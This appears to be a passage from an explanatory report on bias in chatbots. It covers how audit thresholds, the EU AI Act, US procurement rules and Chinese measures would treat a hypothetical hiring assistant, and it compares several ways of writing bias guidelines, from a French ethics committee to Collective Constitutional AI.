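| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the system should refuse | 500 in the question bank | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the system should answer | 500 in the question bank | At most 5% refused |

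Providers draw the 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which must include at least 50 on each kind of discrimination, for a total of at least 450. If the test has the same proportion of discrimination questions as a bank that just meets these minimums, it will have about 225. An assistant could fail 100 of those, almost half, and still score 90% overall if it answered everything else acceptably. A separate pass mark for discrimination would prevent this.

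The limit on refusals is a good idea because it prevents a provider from passing by blocking every mention of ethnicity, gender, age or health. The questions a system should answer include ordinary ones about these topics. A similar limit would have revealed that the blocklist used for C4 was removing harmless pages about gay and lesbian people.

But the checks look at one item at a time. A reviewer could read 4,000 passages in which every nurse is a woman and find nothing discriminatory in any of them. The test questions also cannot detect unequal treatment, because they check each answer on its own.

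### One screening assistant under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads applications for ward manager, asks applicants follow-up questions and ranks them. It has the gap described earlier, inviting 18% of applicants from an ethnic minority and 33% of the others, although their qualifications are similar. The gap arises because the assistant ranks answers in a minority dialect lower.

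The EU's AI Act classes the assistant as a high-risk system. From December 2027, the provider must examine its data for this kind of bias and take steps to reduce it. Article 4a already allows the provider to use real applicants' ethnicity to look for the gap, but it would have to try invented applications first. If those differed only in the name, they would not reveal the gap, and the provider could record this as its reason for using the real data. A hospital that uses the assistant could do the same with its own applicants. European equality law forbids discrimination in hiring regardless, but the AI Act does not specify how small the gap must become.

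U.S. purchasing rules matter only if a federal agency buys the assistant. An agency that asked only for M-26-04's minimum could receive a policy, a system card, a user guide and an email address, and none of these would have to mention the 18%. The Department of Energy would be more likely to find the gap, because it classes AI that serves as a principal basis for employment decisions as high-impact. Officials must therefore assess the AI's effects on civil rights before seeking bids, and the chief AI officer must approve it in writing before the department awards the contract. The contractor would also have to test for ideological bias, perhaps with two applications that differ only in whether the nurse volunteered for the Republicans or the Democrats.

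Training the assistant to judge the content of applicants' writing regardless of dialect makes its rankings more accurate and should be acceptable under the executive order. Adding points for minority applicants would close the measured gap just as well, but it would probably count as the kind of racial adjustment that the order condemns.

In China, the Measures might not apply, because they exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. If they did apply, a tester might ask the assistant whether a hospital should hire women over 40 as ward managers. The assistant could answer fairly and still rank the dialect speakers lower. Article 4 forbids this discrimination, but the prescribed samples and questions would be unlikely to reveal it.

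A company that fixed the assistant for European customers might also have to report the change to the US government. Under GSA's June draft, contractors would have 30 days after winning a contract to disclose whether they had modified a model to comply with rules other than US federal ones.

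## How engineers, social scientists and ethicists write guidelines together

The EU's AI Act and the American purchasing rules leave open how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Deciding that requires knowing what engineers can measure, how people use a chatbot, and what counts as fair treatment. Few people know all three fields, so people who write voluntary guidelines often work in mixed teams. How a team collects opinions and settles disagreements affects what it writes about bias, and sometimes whether it writes about bias at all.

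### A standing committee in France

The French opinion began in July 2019, when the prime minister asked for an inquiry into the ethics of digital technology, with conversational agents as one of three topics. CNPEN, the committee that took on the work that December, had 27 members, including computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers. The computer scientist Laurence Devillers and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum led the smaller working group that prepared the opinion.

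The group held three interviews in early 2020, with a professor of medicine who works on sleep and addiction, a sociologist who also works for the telecoms company Orange, and staff of Easyrecrue, which sells recruitment software. The Easyrecrue interview may be the source of the committee's example of a recruitment chatbot that puts early candidates at a disadvantage.

That summer, the committee sent out a questionnaire on 20 topics, in French and English, mainly to universities and companies. One topic was bias in training. The committee asked whether a chatbot should be unbiased, whether that was possible, and whether chatbots should "mimic human biases or correct them". It also asked who should choose the gender of a chatbot's name, and whether insulting a chatbot with a female voice amounts to abuse of women.

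The committee received 96 replies from individuals and groups, many of them with a background in law or computer science. It held three working sessions to study all the replies instead of counting the answers. Counting how many volunteers wanted chatbots to correct human biases, for example, would have revealed little about what the French public thinks. Reading the replies also showed that developers thought a chatbot would inevitably be unable to give accurate information in some situations, while users saw such mistakes as design failures. The same disagreement could easily arise over a speech recogniser that fails people with a certain accent.

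The drawback is that outsiders cannot trace how the replies affected the text. The committee's summary of the replies covers human-like behaviour, free choice and trust, but not bias. Much of the opinion's discussion of bias was already in the questionnaire, including the example of voice data recorded only from adults and the warning that some biases may be unknown in advance. The replies may have confirmed the committee's views on bias, but there is little sign that they changed them.

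On 15 September 2021, the members present adopted the opinion unanimously. A unanimous vote carries weight with a government, but it is easier to get for general wording. Twenty-seven people can agree much more easily that developers should measure bias than on how to measure it, which may be why the opinion does not specify a measure. The committee could also leave unsettled matters to the eleven research questions it published alongside its recommendations and design principles.

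### Repeated rounds with experts

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions more than once and learn between rounds where they disagreed. Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos (2022), in *Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children*, used it to adapt an existing European checklist. The checklist has 69 questions that developers should ask themselves about any AI system, grouped under seven requirements. The study had four steps:

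1. Four experts, from fields including AI ethics, conversational agents and education, rated every question on their own. They judged how often it applied and how much it mattered, both for children compared with people in general and for conversational agents compared with other AI. Each rating had three levels.
2. The researchers compared the ratings and found that 74% of the answers were similar.
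3. The experts met to discuss the disagreements and the most critical points.
4. Each expert then revised the ratings individually, and the share of similar answers rose to 84%.

The researchers averaged the ratings and combined them:

risk = likelihood × impact

total risk = risk for children × risk for conversational agents

The four requirements with the highest totals were:

| Requirement | Risk for children | Risk for conversational agents | Total risk |
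|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 4.99 | 6.96 | 34.75 |
| Human agency and oversight | 5.21 | 5.87 | 30.59 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4.14 | 5.71 | 23.63 |
| Transparency | 4.56 | 5.14 | 23.43 |

Escobar-Planas and colleagues recommend that developers work through the requirements in this order, but one slightly lower rating would have changed it. Four experts each rated how often the ten fairness questions apply to children, giving 40 ratings. If one expert had lowered one rating by a single step, the total for fairness would have dropped to about 23.3, below the total for transparency.

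The averages also hide how highly the experts rated avoiding unfair bias, because the fairness requirement combines it with accessibility and the participation of the people affected. Avoiding unfair bias scored 33.10 on its own, higher than the total for human agency and oversight. A developer who follows the recommended order may therefore address bias later than the experts' ratings would justify.

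The experts' comments are probably more useful than their scores. They wanted developers to test a system with different children, including vulnerable ones, and to give children a simple way to report problems. One asked for a good way to recover when the system fails to recognise who is speaking. All four found questions about education and personal development missing, a gap that rating the existing 69 questions could not have revealed.

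Experts can agree more after a discussion without giving better answers. In a classic Delphi study, the experts remain anonymous to each other so nobody gives way to the most senior or confident person. These four experts met, and some may have changed their ratings for social reasons. The panel also included no children, although the experts recommended involving children, parents and teachers in design and testing.

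### Interviews with researchers

For *Ethical Challenges for Human–Agent Interaction in Virtual Collaboration at Work*, Hofeditz, Mirbabaie and Ortmann (2024) separately interviewed 15 researchers in computer science, collaboration and ethics about chatbots that support teams working online. The 18 main questions drew on earlier research and on five widely used principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The interviews lasted 24 to 97 minutes. Hofeditz and colleagues then sorted 1,013 passages from the transcripts into categories and compared them with the literature.

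They turned the results into 14 guidelines and the unresolved issues into seven research questions. The experts disagreed, for instance, about who is responsible when a chatbot causes harm. Most blamed the company or managers who had chosen to use it, but some blamed the producer. Under the resulting guideline, companies should appoint a visible person accountable for the chatbot's output, while the wider question of responsibility remains a research question. Leaving a real disagreement open like this is better than averaging it, as the psychiatrists' conflicting scores of 2 and 4 illustrated.

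None of the 14 guidelines directly concerns bias, although the researchers mention discrimination by chatbots in their introduction. This is probably because the interviewers' questions about "justice" covered matters such as threats to solidarity within a team, and the experts answered accordingly. One expert wanted it to be clear to users whether a system might be biased, but none of the guidelines includes this.

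Another expert thought that a chatbot could make more objective personnel decisions than a person because it has no personal sympathies. Hofmann and colleagues' results on dialect are strong evidence against this. Because the experts were interviewed separately, the others could not challenge the claim, as they could have in the next round of a Delphi study.

The mix of disciplines was also uneven. Ethicists were less willing to take part than other researchers, partly because they felt unfamiliar with the technical side. Hofeditz and colleagues interviewed no one specifically as a developer or ordinary employee, but they suggest that both groups could help validate the guidelines.

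### Designing with the people affected

Co-design involves future users before a system is built. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2023) proposes a workshop with three activities. In each, the development team and a group of outsiders, such as users and subject specialists, first work separately and then combine their results.

Suppose a trade union wants a chatbot that advises nurses on pay. The workshop could go like this:

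1. The developers write on cards what the system could do, such as look up pay scales or remember a user's name. The nurses write short scenarios, perhaps about a colleague trained abroad who has no idea what others earn. Together they match abilities to scenarios and discuss any cards left over.
2. The nurses identify the values behind the scenarios, such as fairness and privacy, and rank them. Meanwhile, the developers write requirements, for example that the suggested salary must not depend on the user's name. Both groups then discuss which requirements to accept, change or reject.
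3. Each group draws a flowchart of a conversation. They act out both versions and discuss the differences, and the transcript serves as a first prototype.

Sadek and colleagues settle conflicts in the second activity with value dams and flows, a technique that the SIGDIAL guidelines also recommend. In their framework, the group discusses the requirements and decides which to keep. Discussion lets people revise a requirement that someone opposes, but it favours those who argue well, and a nurse may hesitate to contradict a manager in the same room. Working separately at first should help a little, though Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not fully address differences in power.

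The method's main advantage is that engineers can use its results directly. Sadek and colleagues note that technical staff often do not know what to do with the results of a co-design workshop until someone translates them. A requirement about names, by contrast, can go straight into a counterfactual test.

Sadek and colleagues published the framework with a plan for evaluating it, but no results. They proposed asking a chatbot's intended users to compare a script from the workshop with one an independent designer wrote from the same brief. The users would rate how well each script reflected the values raised in the workshop. This would fairly compare users' impressions of the scripts. A test with paired names would be a useful addition, because the ratings would not show whether the finished chatbot gives Maria and Mark the same advice.

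### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The other methods rely on small groups. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, tried to let a much larger group write the rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The organisers asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

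Four researchers, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth, Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli, then selected statements by their votes, grouped similar ones and rewrote them as principles. They chose the wording used to train the model, although a thousand people had supplied the ideas and votes.

Finally, they trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one Anthropic had written for Claude. In Anthropic's method, called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model also replaces the raters, using the same principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices become preference data.

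The public's model showed less bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. It did equally well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The participants' votes were less polarised than one might expect on a question about values.

This is some of the best evidence that the people who write a guideline can affect a measured bias. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the two constitutions differed in many ways. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. With only one model for each constitution, some of the difference could also come from chance in training. A model that picks fairer answers in a multiple-choice test may still give unequal advice in conversation.

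*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Speakers of a dialect can lose to a majority of raters on whether a joke is offensive, and then to a majority of citizens on the principle that would have protected them. If a simple majority chooses the statements, a representative sample guarantees that a small group can be outvoted.

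Polis has a measure that can reduce the problem, called group-aware consensus. The software sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote and, roughly, multiplies the levels of support:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

Suppose participants fall into two opinion groups, one of 800 people and one of 200. One rule has the support of 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one, or 76% overall. Another has the support of 75% of each group. The first rule would narrowly win a simple vote, but on group-aware consensus it scores 0.18 and the second scores 0.56. However, the software only protects groups that vote differently from others. Speakers of a dialect who disagree among themselves, or who mostly share the majority's views on other matters, may never be identified as a group.

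### OpenAI asks the public about its own rules

OpenAI used public opinion differently, to find out how far people agreed with a rulebook it already had, the Model Spec. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that their views largely matched the Model Spec. The company turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. It also released the data for other researchers to examine.

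This approach has a practical advantage over the 2023 experiment because it changed the rules for products that many people use. But it gives the public less influence, since OpenAI wrote the original text and decided which objections to accept. A worldwide sample of this size would also include few or no speakers of most languages. Overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that Javanese speakers, for example, think the rules suit them. A company could find out by running separate surveys for groups that its tests show it serves badly.

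### Where collaboration breaks down

Inviting several disciplines does not ensure that they work well together. Sadek and Mougenot (2023), in *Exploring Links between Conversational Agent Design Challenges and Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, start from 13 problems that another team had gathered from published studies and interviews with experts. Several of them could easily lead to bias:

- Teams underestimate the preparation that a chatbot needs and release it too early.
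- They underestimate the legal, ethical and organisational issues.
- They put too little work into managing the training data.
- They leave out people who know the subject, such as nurses for a medical chatbot.
- They do not keep monitoring or updating the system after its launch.

Sadek and Mougenot divide the problems into two kinds. The first kind comes from poor communication between team members, who may have different goals or use the same word differently. For example, a statistician and an ethicist could both call the same salary advice "unbiased" and mean different things.

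For such problems, Sadek and Mougenot recommend boundary objects, which are things that people from different fields can all use and discuss. The cards and flowcharts in the co-design workshop are examples. A table of error rates by user group would also work, because the engineer can calculate the rates and the ethicist can ask whether the differences are acceptable.

Problems of team culture take longer to solve. People from different disciplines have different standards of evidence and sometimes a low opinion of each other. An engineer may trust a score from 100,000 test questions and dismiss 15 long interviews as anecdotes, while a sociologist may think the questions have little to do with how people talk. Sadek and Mougenot suggest that teams agree on clear roles and shared practices, and pay more attention to the values of the people affected.

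Their paper is an opinion piece, and they ask other researchers to test the links they propose. Some of the 13 problems probably have little to do with mixing disciplines. A team of only engineers can also rush a release, particularly if a competitor is about to launch something similar. An ethicist who joins such a team will make little difference without the authority to delay the launch.

### Do guidelines change what developers do?

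The best-known experiment on this question suggests that reading a guideline has little effect. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Participants who were explicitly told to consider the ACM code did not make noticeably different decisions from the others.

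The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size, each had 84 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, groups of that size can differ by about 15 percentage points by chance. Eleven scenarios together give a more precise result than one, so a large effect is unlikely. But a single session is very different from working for years in a company that trains its staff on a code and enforces it.

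Researchers have since given several reasons why guidelines may have little influence. Sadek and colleagues cite studies that counted more than 80 documents with ethical guidelines for AI and more than 300 guidelines for voice interfaces, so many that it is hard for a developer to choose among them. They also cite findings that people who build conversational agents seldom follow design processes from research and work mostly by trial and error. Many engineers regard social questions as extra work beyond their technical duties.

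Yet developers do want advice. For *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine researchers, eight practitioners and ten frequent users of conversational systems, and the practitioners repeatedly asked for design guidelines. According to Mildner and colleagues, guidelines made specifically for conversational systems are scarce, and practitioners borrow rules written for screens and buttons. Such guidelines could be scarce despite the large counts if most existing documents do not address the decisions that a chatbot developer has to make.

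A chatbot can also follow a principle and still be biased. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) examines a career-advice chatbot that a European public employment service built on ChatGPT and launched in early 2024. The chatbot technically avoided discrimination by suggesting a range of careers, but its recommendations subtly reinforced gender stereotypes. The researchers selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations from 16,908 sessions and found 32 ways its answers conflicted with values such as truthfulness. They deliberately looked for problems, so these numbers do not show how common the problems were. The service also collected no demographic data beyond what users typed, so it is difficult to compare how the chatbot treated different groups.

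Motnikar and colleagues blame such failures partly on guidelines that organisations and regulators write without knowing how people will use a system. In their view, these guidelines are often vague or contradictory, or leave out important concerns. A developer who checks only for the gender and race discrimination named in a guideline could still release a chatbot that discriminates by caste. Sadek and colleagues add that general principles leave interpretation to the developer and can encourage people to comply without thinking about the consequences.

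A principle can influence a system without changing a developer's mind if the company builds it into its procedures. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the document significantly better on a set of challenging prompts than its best system had in May 2024. The company attributed most of the improvement to better training, but conceded that some might come from changes to the rules. Because a score can rise when the rules become easier to follow, the company should also test old and new models against the same version.

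The Collective Constitutional AI experiment supports this reply more directly, because the researchers used the principles to train the model and its bias score then improved. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than thousands of separate choices by raters.

Even with procedures in place, vague guidelines can still cause harm. *C3AI* cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about what is good for humanity were enough to train a relatively harmless assistant, but specific principles gave better control over details of its behaviour. Most of the bias that remains in current assistants is in such details. A general principle may well stop a chatbot from insulting women, but is less likely to stop it from suggesting nursing to a woman and engineering to a man with the same interests.

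When a company turns a vague principle into training examples and tests, someone has to decide what the principle means. If the career chatbot's developers had interpreted "avoid discrimination" as "suggest a range of careers", their tests would have found nothing wrong, whereas a counterfactual test with male and female names might have revealed the stereotypes before the launch. The engineer who writes the test often makes this decision alone, but advice from a careers counsellor or a sociologist would probably be most useful at this point.

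None of these studies compared the chatbots that teams build with and without a guideline. A researcher could give 40 small teams the same task, such as building a careers chatbot, and randomly assign half of them a set of principles and the other half the same principles plus a required test on paired names. The researcher would then check all 40 chatbots for bias, using names and requests that none of the teams had seen. If the teams required to run the test built fairer chatbots, that would be good evidence for including the test in the guideline.
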